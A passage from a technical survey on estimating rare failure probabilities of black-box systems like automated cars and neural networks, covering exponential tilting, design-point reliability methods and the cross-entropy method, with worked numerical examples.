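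*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for starting with the estimate because it completes all three tasks. The tester finds failures while learning where they occur, and can then identify the one with the highest nominal density. This is true when the estimation succeeds, but a tester has to find many failures before fitting a proposal to them. The survey notes that, in principle, any of the search methods can supply these failures. For a system that almost never fails, some kind of search therefore has to come first, even if it is part of the estimation procedure.

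Sarkar and Czarnecki combined search with estimation for a car that cuts in front of an automated one. They described the human driver by how much the driver cares about the gap, the time to collision and making progress. Each of these three traits can be positive or negative, which gives eight types of behaviour, such as cutting in fast and close with little time to spare. Their algorithm first searches for the type most likely to cause a dangerous event, then adjusts the strength of each trait within that type. The resulting driver model serves as the proposal, so the tester gets both a probability estimate and a description of the dangerous behaviour. They report speed-ups of 33 percent over the cross-entropy method and about 10,000 times over plain Monte Carlo.

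A tester can also keep the search separate from the estimate. They might centre a proposal on a failure that adaptive stress testing has found, or run several searches to find a centre for each failure mode. Dietrich and colleagues draw new cases from a mixture of two distributions, one uniform over the region their search picked out and the other nominal. Both densities are known, so every new case has a valid weight, and if half the draws are nominal, no weight can exceed 2. The nominal draws keep the estimate unbiased even if the search missed some failures, although a small sample may contain none of those failures.

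## Shifting the distribution toward the most likely failure

A tester who has found the most likely failure can centre the proposal on it. If the nominal distribution is normal, the tester moves its mean to that failure and keeps its spread the same. This shift is a special case of exponential tilting, which Siegmund used for sequential tests. For a system with one input, a few lines of algebra give the exact reduction in the number of samples needed.

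### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting multiplies the nominal density f(x) by an exponential factor and rescales the result:

f_θ(x) = exp(θx) · f(x) / M(θ).

Here M(θ) is the average of exp(θx) under the nominal distribution, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. A positive θ makes large values more common. For a standard normal distribution, M(θ) is exp(θ²/2), and the tilted density is normal with mean θ and variance 1. For an exponential distribution, a positive θ raises the mean, so lengthening the neutron flights in the shielding example was also a tilt. If the upper tail is too heavy, as in a lognormal distribution, M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, so no positive tilt exists.

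Suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails whenever it exceeds 4. Then p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10 percent. Tilting with θ = 4 moves the mean to 4, the most likely failure, and half the draws now fail. The weight of a draw x is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x),

which is 0.000335 at x = 4 and smaller for anything above it.

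The number of runs depends on the second moment, the average of the squared contribution Z of a single draw. Averaging w² over the proposal is the same as averaging w over the nominal distribution, because one factor of w converts one density into the other. With φ for the standard normal density,

E[Z²] = ∫ exp(8 − 4x) φ(x) dx, taken from 4 to infinity.

Completing the square gives exp(−4x) φ(x) = exp(8) φ(x + 4), so

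E[Z²] = exp(16) ∫ φ(x + 4) dx = exp(16) · Q(8),

where Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. The two factors are 8.886 × 10⁶ and 6.221 × 10⁻¹⁶, and their product is 5.528 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by p², which is 1.003 × 10⁻⁹, gives 5.51. Subtracting 1 leaves 4.51, the squared relative error of one draw, and dividing that by 0.1² gives 451 runs.

The same steps give a second moment of exp(θ²) · Q(4 + θ) for a proposal centred on any other value θ.

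| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Runs for 10 percent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 0.003% | 3,160,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,270 |
| 4 | 50% | 451 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,175 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1,100,000 |

The best mean is about 4.12, but it saves only four runs over a mean of 4. A proposal centred on 8 is almost as wasteful as not shifting at all. Nearly every draw from it fails, but few land just above 4, where most of the failure probability lies.

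### Efficiency as failures become rarer

If the threshold rises from 4 to a and the mean of the proposal rises with it, the second moment becomes exp(a²) · Q(2a). At a = 8, p is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the tester needs 929 runs. At a = 16, p is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ and the tester needs about 1,900. The number of runs grows without limit, roughly in proportion to a, but it only doubles between a = 8 and a = 16, while p falls by 42 orders of magnitude.

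L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic robustness of estimators in rare-event simulation*, define the two criteria that researchers usually apply to this kind of growth. An estimator has bounded relative error if the relative error of one draw stays below some fixed number however small p becomes. A fixed number of runs is then enough for any p. Logarithmic efficiency is weaker, and requires that

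ln E[Z²] / (2 ln p) → 1 as p → 0.

The ratio cannot exceed 1, because E[Z²] is at least p². For plain Monte Carlo it is always one half, since Z is 0 or 1, which makes E[Z²] equal to p. An estimator that meets the criterion may need more runs as p falls, but the number needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.

The shifted normal proposal is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. For large a, ln Q(2a) is close to −2a², so the numerator, a² + ln Q(2a), is close to −a². The denominator, 2 ln p, is also close to −a², and the difference between the two grows only like the logarithm of a. Their ratio therefore approaches 1, rising from 0.918 at a = 4 to 0.967 at a = 8 and 0.989 at a = 16. The relative error still grows in proportion to the square root of a.

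This is typical of tilting. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider the probability that the average of many independent, light-tailed variables exceeds a threshold above their mean. Drawing on John Sadowsky's 1993 results, they state that the only logarithmically efficient fixed tilt is the one that moves the mean exactly to the threshold, and that no fixed tilt has bounded relative error. In the normal example, a proposal that moves the mean only halfway to the threshold needs 5,270 runs when the threshold is 4 and 4.1 million when it is 8. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) note that an efficient proposal is not easy to construct in practice, and they analyse the sample size that a suboptimal one requires.

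Even the right tilt loses precision, because its failing draws overshoot the threshold by too much. A standard normal variable that exceeds 4 does so by 0.23 on average, and one that exceeds 16 does so by only 0.06. Failing draws from the shifted distribution exceed either threshold by 0.80 on average. As the threshold rises, more of these draws land where the nominal density is negligible, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a remedy for sums, which is to choose a new tilt after each term based on the sum's remaining distance from the threshold. The sum then ends close to the threshold, and for normal terms the estimator has bounded relative error.

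Neither criterion guarantees that the tester can measure the relative error from the sample. In an example from L'Ecuyer and colleagues, a repairable system has two types of component, and one proposal's relative error shrinks to zero as breakdowns become rarer. When their rarity parameter is 0.1, one route to failure turns up about once in 10¹² draws and contributes about 10,000 times p when it does. It adds only 10⁻⁴ to the squared relative error but 10⁴ to the average fourth power of Z/p, which controls how accurately the tester can estimate the variance from a sample. Making that route 10,000 times as frequent in the proposal solves the problem.

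### The design-point procedure

Structural engineers reduce problems with many inputs to something close to the one-variable example. Suppose an automated car detects a stopped vehicle at a distance that is normally distributed with mean 50 metres and standard deviation 6 metres. The car's stopping distance is independent of the detection distance and also normally distributed, with mean 20 metres and standard deviation 4.5 metres. The car crashes if its stopping distance exceeds the detection distance.

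The engineer first converts the inputs to independent standard normal variables, here u₁ = (detection distance − 50)/6 and u₂ = (stopping distance − 20)/4.5. The engineer replaces a non-normal input with the standard normal value that has the same probability of being exceeded. For example, an exponential delay with mean one second exceeds 10.36 seconds with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so 10.36 seconds becomes 4. The conversion also works for heavy-tailed inputs, which have no exponential tilt in their original units. If the inputs depend on each other, the engineer converts them one at a time, using the distribution of each input given the ones already converted.

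In the new coordinates the limit-state function, detection distance minus stopping distance, is

g(u) = 30 + 6u₁ − 4.5u₂,

and the car crashes when g falls below zero. The design point is the failure nearest the origin. A common search algorithm starts at the origin, replaces g with its tangent plane, moves to the nearest point where that plane reaches zero, and repeats until the point stops moving. This g is already flat, so one step reaches the design point, u = (−3.2, 2.4), where both distances are 30.8 metres. It lies at distance β = 4 from the origin.

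The first-order reliability method treats everything beyond the tangent plane at the design point as failure. Because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, the estimate is Q(β), or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is exact in this example. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) credits the method to papers by Hasofer and Lind in 1974 and Rackwitz and Fiessler in 1978. According to *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), it is a standard solution in structural reliability, mainly because it takes little computation. The method also gives importance factors, which are the squared components of the direction to the design point. They are 0.8² = 0.64 for the detection distance and 0.6² = 0.36 for the stopping distance, so a developer would look at the sensors before the brakes.

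Most boundaries are curved, and the second-order reliability method corrects for this. In the formula that Karl Breitung published in 1984,

p ≈ Q(β) · ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

the κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary at the design point, positive where it bends away from the origin. With β = 4 and a single curvature of 0.75, the correction halves the first-order estimate to 1.58 × 10⁻⁵. If the boundary is a parabola with that curvature, the exact value is 1.53 × 10⁻⁵. The correction becomes unreliable when the boundary bends strongly towards the origin. A system with two inputs that fails everywhere outside a circle of radius 4 has a failure probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the first-order estimate. It has no single nearest failure, and the second-order formula divides by zero.

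Both methods return a number without any measure of its error. To get one, the engineer can draw inputs from a normal distribution centred on the design point u*, run the system on them, and weight each failure by exp(β²/2 − u*·u). These weights make the estimate unbiased for a failure region of any shape. The car example again needs 451 runs, because both the weight and the outcome depend only on how far a draw lies along the line from the origin through u*. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) explains that this choice of centre assumes a small neighbourhood of the most likely failure contains most of the failure probability. The policy that crashed after any three hard brakings violates this assumption, since its most likely crash contributed less than 1 percent of p.

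### Proposals that follow the failure boundary

Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, worked out how the plain shift loses precision when a system has many normal inputs and a curved boundary. They multiplied every input by the square root of a noise strength ε and kept the failure region fixed, so failures become rarer as ε shrinks. They proved that the relative error of one draw grows as ε^(−1/4), so dividing ε by 16 doubles the relative error. In the one-variable example, shrinking ε is equivalent to raising the threshold a in proportion to 1/√ε, so this is the square-root growth found above. Using the Kullback-Leibler criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis, they obtained the same rate for the number of draws needed.

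The cause is also the same. Perpendicular to the failure boundary, the shifted draws spread over a distance proportional to √ε, but the failures that matter lie within a distance proportional to ε of the boundary, so only a fraction of the draws, proportional to √ε, has appreciable weight.

With one input the cure is simple. Instead of a normal distribution centred on 4, the tester draws from an exponential distribution that starts at 4 and has mean 1/4. The weight is then

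w(x) = (φ(4)/4) · exp(−(x − 4)²/2),

which hardly varies over the range where the draws fall. A single run has a relative error of 10.2 percent, about the same as 451 runs with the shifted normal distribution, and the figure improves as the threshold rises.

With many inputs, the tester does not know exactly where the boundary runs, so Li and colleagues approximate it with the curved surface from the second-order method. They draw a position along the boundary from a normal distribution, narrowed or widened to suit the curvature, then add an exponentially distributed distance beyond the approximate surface. Because the true failure region may extend to the near side of that surface, they place a small share of the draws there, proportional to √ε. They note that an earlier suggestion omitted these draws and would have given a biased estimate. The relative error of the new proposal shrinks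 as ε^(1/4), although the proof covers only draws within a fixed distance of the design point along the boundary.

Their other remedy keeps the shifted normal proposal and adds a control variate, a second quantity computed from the same draws, whose true average is known from a formula. Here, the quantity is what each draw would have contributed to the estimate if the approximate surface were the real boundary. If its sample average is 10 percent too high, the main estimate is probably too high as well, and the tester lowers it accordingly. Li and colleagues proved that this keeps the relative error bounded as ε shrinks, for a version of the estimator that discards extremely distant draws.

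Li and colleagues tested the methods on a pair of equations describing two quantities that random pushes drive away from rest. Each simulated path had 2,000 time steps with two pushes per step, for 4,000 random inputs in total. A path failed if a weighted sum of the two quantities ended above 3. They ran 100,000 paths at each of 16 noise strengths, and the failure probability ranged from 0.19 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. As the noise weakened, plain Monte Carlo soon found no failures, and the error of the plain shift rose at about the predicted rate. It levelled off with the control variate and fell steadily with the curved proposal. Combining the curved proposal with a control variate gave the smallest errors, though Li and colleagues have no proof for the combination. With a version of the cross-entropy method, the median error stayed constant, but occasional errors were much larger.

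A harder test used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. Failure meant that the wave at one point exceeded a set height. The table gives the median relative errors from 10,000 draws with 4,000 random inputs.

| Failure probability | Plain shift | Shift with control variate | Curved proposal | Damped curved proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
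| 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.4% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The curved proposal did worse than the plain shift at the highest noise strength, where p was about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The boundary bends so sharply at the design point that the curved proposal is only 13 percent as wide as the nominal distribution in one direction. When failures are fairly common, many lie further out in that direction. The proposal seldom reaches them, and the few it does reach have large weights. Li and colleagues therefore added the damped version, which weakens the curvature correction as the noise increases.

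For the probabilities that safety testers usually care about, most of the reduction in runs comes from the shift. In the first row of the table, plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.9 billion runs to match the 6.6 percent error that the shift achieves with 10,000. The damped curved proposal reduces the number of runs by a further factor of about six. The growth in error that Li and colleagues removed only doubles the error as the failure probability falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so it matters much less than putting the centre in the right place. The errors barely changed when they increased the number of inputs from 1,000 to 4,000, although high dimension can ruin the weights of other proposals.

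Line sampling, an older technique, avoids the overshoot by drawing random lines instead of points. The tester picks lines parallel to the direction of the design point, finds where each one crosses the failure boundary, and averages the normal tail probabilities beyond the crossings. In the car example, every line crosses at distance 4, so one line gives p exactly. But finding each crossing takes several simulator runs, and a line may cross the boundary more than once.

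### What learned systems can supply

Li and colleagues say their methods need gradients, a sufficiently smooth boundary and a single dominant design point. Structural models often meet these conditions, but learned systems only partly meet them.

The gradient is the slope of the severity score with respect to every input. Estimating it by nudging 4,000 inputs one at a time takes about 4,000 extra runs per search step, so a practical search needs a program that computes the derivatives directly. This is easy for neural networks. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) criticise earlier work for treating classifiers as black boxes when deep-learning software makes their gradients readily available. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) guide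 the sampling with adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that look for a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. If the nominal distribution is normal noise around an image, the smallest such change is the design point.

Tit and Furon's method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of small images, but they acknowledge that it depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They also tested classifiers in isolation, whereas a neural controller acts inside a simulator. The severity score then depends on both, so the tester has to differentiate the simulator as well. Li and colleagues could do this because they had written their wave equation in differentiable code. Lee and colleagues could not have done it with ACAS X, which they received as a compiled program.

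Contact between objects causes a different difficulty. If a robot's gripper arrives slightly late, it may knock a cup over instead of grasping it, and the score jumps. Discrete decisions have the same effect. A driving policy that either brakes or keeps its speed may switch between the two when the gap changes by a centimetre. The gradient on one side of the switch describes only the behaviour on that side, so it can't reveal a failure region that begins at the switch. If the score is just pass or fail, the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

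Following the slope also assumes that the score falls towards the nearest failure. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes that some adaptive importance sampling methods depend on a similar assumption.

Without gradients, a tester can still centre the proposal on a failure found by adaptive stress testing or another black-box search. However, the tester can't be sure that this failure is the nearest one, and can't use the curvature corrections. Li and colleagues also mention gradient-free alternatives, such as subset simulation, which approaches failure through a series of less severe events. They describe these alternatives as robust but usually lacking strong efficiency guarantees.

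The requirement that one point dominate is the hardest to check. Any failure beyond the tangent plane at the design point has a weight of at most exp(−β²/2), but a failure on the near side has a larger weight, with no upper limit. In the one-variable calculation, Q(8) is the probability that a normal variable centred on −4 exceeds 4. With many inputs, the second moment likewise depends on how often a normal distribution centred on −u* produces a failure. The design point therefore has to be the failure nearest to −u* as well as the one nearest to the origin. If it is not, the shifted estimate can be less precise than plain Monte Carlo.

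For some small networks, researchers can find every failure point that the proposal distribution needs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the boundary of its failure region is made of flat facets. The algorithm finds the nearest failure with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. It then excludes everything beyond the tangent plane at that point and repeats the search until no failures remain. The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found, and Bai and colleagues proved that it is logarithmically efficient.

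One test used a network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons to classify telescope images, each summarised by ten numbers. Failure meant that random noise changed a correct classification. The algorithm found 217 dominant points for the network and 53 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of several decision trees. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output is constant between jumps, but the exact search does not need one. The dominant points need not represent separate failure modes, since a single connected region with corners or inward curves can require many of them. With all the points in the mixture, 50,000 draws gave tight confidence intervals for both models.

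Finding every dominant point may require too much computation to be practical in high dimensions, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper on probabilistic efficiency. They proved that shifting the sampling distribution to only the most likely of these points still gives a close estimate with high probability, provided that the number of draws stays moderate.

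## Learning the shift in stages: the cross-entropy method

Bai and colleagues had the network's internal parameters, so they could search for dominant points. A tester who has only a simulator and a severity score can use the runs to decide where to move the proposal. In the cross-entropy method, the tester treats the most severe tenth of ordinary runs as failures, fits a proposal to them, and samples from it. The new runs are more severe, so their most severe tenth is closer to real failure. The tester repeats these steps until the most severe tenth are all real failures.

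### The algorithm

Suppose that higher scores mean greater severity and that a run fails when its score reaches γ. The tester first chooses the number N of runs per stage, a fraction ρ, and a family of distributions that includes the nominal one. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives the procedure as follows.

1. Draw N cases from the current proposal, which is the nominal distribution in the first stage, and run the system on each.
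2. Set an intermediate threshold at the score that a fraction ρ of the runs reach. If this is above γ, use γ.
3. Compute the weight of each run at or beyond the threshold (an elite run).
4. Refit the proposal by weighted maximum likelihood, which means choosing the member of the family with the largest weighted sum of log densities over the elite runs.
5. If the threshold is still below γ, return to step 1 with the new proposal. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample from the new proposal and estimate p from its weighted failures.

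A version for optimisation has the same name but leaves out the weights. It looks for the most severe case, however improbable, so its final distribution does not approximate the distribution of failures in normal use.

### Deriving the refit

The refit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the zero-variance proposal h to a member g_v of the family, where v stands for the adjustable parameters. The divergence splits into two sums:

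D(v) = Σ h(x) ln h(x) − Σ h(x) ln g_v(x).

Only the second sum depends on v, so the best v is the one that makes it largest. Because h(x) is f(x)/p for failures and zero otherwise,

Σ h(x) ln g_v(x) = (1/p) Σ f(x) · 1(x ∈ A) · ln g_v(x).

The unknown p only rescales this sum and has no effect on which v is best. The tester can therefore aim at h without knowing p. Given draws x₁, …, x_N from the current proposal, with weights wᵢ, the sample version is to maximise

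(1/N) Σ wᵢ · 1(xᵢ ∈ A) · ln g_v(xᵢ).

In the early stages, few or no draws fall in A, so the algorithm replaces A with the set of cases beyond the intermediate threshold.

For a normal distribution with mean v and variance 1, ln g_v(x) is −(x − v)²/2 plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − v) = 0, and so

v = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums running over the elite draws. Kroese and colleagues show that the fit is a weighted average of this kind for every exponential family. With a free variance, the tester also averages the squares. For an input with a few discrete values, the new probability of each value is its share of the elite weight.

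Rubinstein's earlier method, which minimised the variance, has no such formula and needs a numerical search. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002), in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*, warn that this search may find only a local optimum.

For the system that fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, the method takes three stages with ρ = 10 percent, a fixed variance of 1 and unlimited draws.

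| Stage | Mean sampled from | Share of draws that fail | Threshold | Fitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |

In the first stage, a tenth of nominal draws exceed 1.28, and their average is 1.76. A tenth of the draws centred on 1.76 exceed 3.04. Suppose three of these are 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0. Their weights are 0.0202, 0.0120 and 0.0042, so their weighted average is 3.30, compared with a plain average of 3.5. In the third stage, a tenth of the draws would exceed 4.60, so the threshold stops at 4. The final mean of 4.23 is the average of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds 4. A proposal centred there needs 450 runs for a relative error of 10 percent, three more than a proposal centred on the best possible mean, 4.12.

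### A worked run

With a limited number of draws, the thresholds and fitted parameters are estimates. De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five links whose lengths are independent and exponentially distributed. Failure means the shortest route across the network is at least 2 units long. They used 1,000 draws per stage and ρ = 10 percent. The thresholds rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2.

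| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal mean | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fitted mean | 1.692 | 1.901 | 0.129 | 0.712 | 0.564 |

The method lengthened the first two links most and left the third almost unchanged, without prior information about which links matter. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave a failure probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated relative error of 3 percent. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million draws for the same precision and gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵.

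The same stages can also work in reverse, finding the threshold that a quantity exceeds with a given probability. Kroese and colleagues simulated a project with ten activities of random length and looked for the duration it exceeds with probability 10⁻⁵. They found 18.08 time units, with an estimated relative error of 0.1 percent. A safety tester could use this version to set a margin.

### Choosing the settings

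The proposal family matters most, because more sampling cannot produce a proposal better than the family's best member. A family with few parameters is easier to fit. In one problem with ten inputs, Kroese and colleagues described each case by a direction and a distance from the origin and fitted only the mean distance. Three stages of 1,000 draws were enough to find it. A final sample of a million draws then gave an estimated probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 1.2 percent. Fitting only the distance works when distance makes a case severe, but it would waste most draws if failures lay in one direction.

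A smaller ρ reaches failure in fewer stages but leaves fewer elite runs for the fit. In the normal example, lowering ρ from 10 to 1 percent reduces the number of stages from three to two, but it also reduces the number of elite runs in a stage of 1,000 from 100 to 10. De Boer and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 percent, and O'Kelly and colleagues usually chose between 1 and 20 percent. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2026) gives 5 to 10 percent as typical.

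The number of runs per stage should grow with the number of parameters. For optimisation, De Boer and colleagues suggest five to ten runs per parameter in some problems, but estimation usually needs more because only the elite runs enter the fit and their weights are unequal. In the second stage of the normal example, 100 elite draws are equivalent to about 80 equally weighted ones. A normal distribution over ten inputs with a free mean and covariance has 65 parameters, so even 100 elite runs are few. Beh, Morio and Simatos say that estimating the covariance limits the method to about ten inputs. Kroese and colleagues suggest that each stage can be much smaller than the final sample, for instance 1,000 draws compared with 100,000.

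Smoothing moves the parameters only part of the way to their newly fitted values:

new parameters = α · fitted parameters + (1 − α) · old parameters.

Smoothing protects the proposal from one unlucky sample. De Boer and colleagues found that α between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best in optimisation. With α = 0.7, the normal example takes four stages and ends with a mean of 3.98, which is about as efficient as a mean of 4.23. O'Kelly and colleagues smooth by fitting the next proposal to a mixture of the current one and the elite distribution. For families described by their averages, this gives the same formula.

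Reusing earlier draws can save simulator time. In the normal example, the third-stage draws came from a proposal centred on 3.32, and 1,000 of them estimate p with a relative error of 8 percent. Each draw must keep the weight from the proposal that produced it, because dividing by the density of a later proposal would give a wrong answer. The tester also stops at a stage because enough of its runs failed, so an estimate from those runs can be slightly too high on average. Fresh draws avoid this bias. Combining stages according to their apparent precision biases the estimate downward, because a stage that happened to miss a heavily weighted failure has both a low estimate and a small apparent error.

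### When each run only passes or fails

Without a severity score, the method has no intermediate thresholds. If fewer than a fraction ρ of the runs fail, the run at the quantile is a pass, so every run counts as elite and the fit returns the nominal distribution. The tester could instead fit the proposal only to the runs that failed, but for p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, a stage of 1,000 nominal draws has only a 3 percent chance of containing a failure. If it contained exactly one, the new proposal would centre on that case.

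A tester who already has a failure can skip the stages. In the basic version that Kroese and colleagues describe, the first sample can come from any member of the family, including one centred on a failure that adaptive stress testing has found. If the search found a failure at 6 in the normal example, a single weighted refit with unlimited draws centred there would move the mean to 4.23. With a limited sample, the refit can only use failures near the starting point, so it may miss a separate failure mode.

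Some systems pass and fail on the same input, for example because their sensors are noisy. Repeated runs then supply a graded measure, the share s(x) of runs on input x that fail. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) fits a mixture to a target density proportional to

f(x) · √(s(x)(1 − s(x))/n + s(x)²),

where n is the total number of simulation runs. For inputs that fail fairly often this is close to f(x)s(x). The repetitions help only where s(x) is large enough for some of them to fail.

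### Using every run in the fit

The standard method discards 90 percent of each sample when it refits the proposal, as *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) points out. Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub repaired this in 2019 with the improved cross-entropy method. It replaces the yes-or-no failure indicator with a smooth function,

Φ((score − γ)/σ),

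where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The smoothing width σ shrinks from stage to stage, and as it approaches zero, the function approaches the original indicator.

With σ = 2 in the normal example, a draw at 4 counts as half a failure and a draw at 2 as 16 percent of one. With σ = 0.5, the draw at 2 counts for almost nothing. With unlimited draws, the fitted mean would be 0.98 for σ = 2, 3.42 for σ = 0.5 and 4.23 as σ approaches 0. The smooth function lets all the samples contribute to the fit, as Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*.

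The algorithm picks σ so that the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is as close as possible to a target, and the tester no longer chooses ρ. Setting this target is equivalent to setting an effective sample size. With a target of 4, for instance, 1,000 runs count as about 59 equally weighted ones. The algorithm stops when the smoothed indicator is close enough to the real one on the current sample, and estimates p from that sample. The smoothing still requires a severity score, because with only pass or fail every safe run would count equally.

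### Fitting mixtures

A single normal distribution is a poor fit for separate failure modes. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input is above 4 or below −4. If only the mean can move, the elite draws on the two sides average to about 0, so the fitted mean stays there and the threshold never rises above 1.64. If the variance can change too, the method fits a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 4.23. This covers both modes but puts many draws in the safe region between them, and needs about 1,750 runs for a relative error of 10 percent. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 4.23 and −4.23, needs 450 runs for the same error.

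The best mixture has no closed-form solution, so testers use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each draw came from each component. It then refits every component by a weighted average, multiplying each draw's importance weight by that probability. The tester usually has to choose the number of components, and the harm from a bad choice can outweigh the benefit of using a mixture.

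Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub (2019), in *Cross entropy based importance sampling using Gaussian densities*, used a clustering algorithm to choose the number of mixture components, but a single normal distribution outperformed the mixture in their tests. *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy* (2011) reports that exponential tilting performs very badly in some settings where a mixture would help, but that a good mixture is hard to select. These results are compatible because extra components help only when there are separate regions to cover and enough draws to fit them.

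For problems with more inputs, the improved method uses a different mixture, which models direction and distance from the origin separately. *Cross Entropy Method and Improved Cross Entropy Method*, a software page from the Technical University of Munich, recommends this family over normal families in moderately high dimensions and advises against normal families above 20 dimensions.

### The safe variant

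*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, by Zhiwei Gao and George Karniadakis, addresses two weaknesses of the improved method. First, the direction-and-distance mixture has light tails, so it rarely produces draws far beyond earlier ones and approaches very rare failures slowly. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed distribution of distances. All draws come from this distribution at first, and its share falls towards zero as σ shrinks. Second, the number of components is fixed. Their method starts with 20 and adds a penalty to the fit that shrinks redundant components until it can remove them.

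They repeated each test 50 times with 1,000 draws per stage. The table shows the hardest setting of two problems with two inputs each. The error is the gap between the average estimate and a reference value from plain Monte Carlo, and the variation is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs divided by their average.

| Problem and method | Error | Variation | Average stages |
|---|---|---|---|
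| Four modes, safe variant | 1.5% | 9.1% | 3.3 |
| Four modes, improved method with 2 components | 3.7% | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| Four modes, improved method with 4 components | 57.8% | 100.3% | 11.7 |
| Three modes, safe variant | 8.4% | 15.2% | 2.2 |
| Three modes, improved method with 3 components | 24.2% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| Three modes, improved method with 6 components | 30.9% | 32.2% | 5.0 |

In the first problem, two of the four modes hold most of the failure probability. Giving the improved method a component for every mode made it much worse, which Gao and Karniadakis attribute to unbalanced weights. In the second problem, the improved method tended to miss the third mode. With three components, its runs differed by only 7.4 percent, but their average was off by 24 percent, so repeating the run would not have exposed the error.

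The safe variant was more accurate in both problems, but its error in the second problem grew from 0.3 to 8.4 percent as failures became rarer. It had no advantage in the easiest setting of a third test, a vibrating structure with ten random inputs. The heavy-tailed part widens the search in the early stages but has almost disappeared by the last stage, so it gives the final estimate little protection against a mode that the search missed.

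### How a run goes wrong

The thresholds can stall below γ. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein worked out an exact example in which the score is the smallest of several exponential variables. Suppose a car has five cameras that each recover from glare independently, after an exponentially distributed time with mean 1 second. The car crashes only if all five are still blinded after 2 seconds, which has probability e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The score is the time until the first camera recovers, and the proposal can change the mean recovery times.

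With ρ = 10 percent and unlimited draws, the first five thresholds are 0.46, 0.67, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 seconds. Each refit sets the mean recovery time to one second more than the last threshold. The next threshold is only 0.46 times that mean, the level that a tenth of the new runs reach, so the thresholds never pass 0.85 seconds. A larger sample cannot fix this, so ρ has to be smaller. By the formula in Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, the method reaches 2 seconds only if ρ is at most 3.6 percent. With ρ = 3 percent, it gets there in the sixth stage.

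Testers seldom know the right ρ beforehand, so Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein adjust it during the run. They lower ρ if the threshold has not risen by a minimum amount, and enlarge the sample if no ρ produces that rise. They proved that this version finishes after a finite number of stages, provided every member of the family can produce a failure. A stall is easy to see in the list of thresholds. To guard against a late setback, O'Kelly and colleagues keep the proposal from the stage with the most severe quantile, which worked consistently better for them than keeping the last one.

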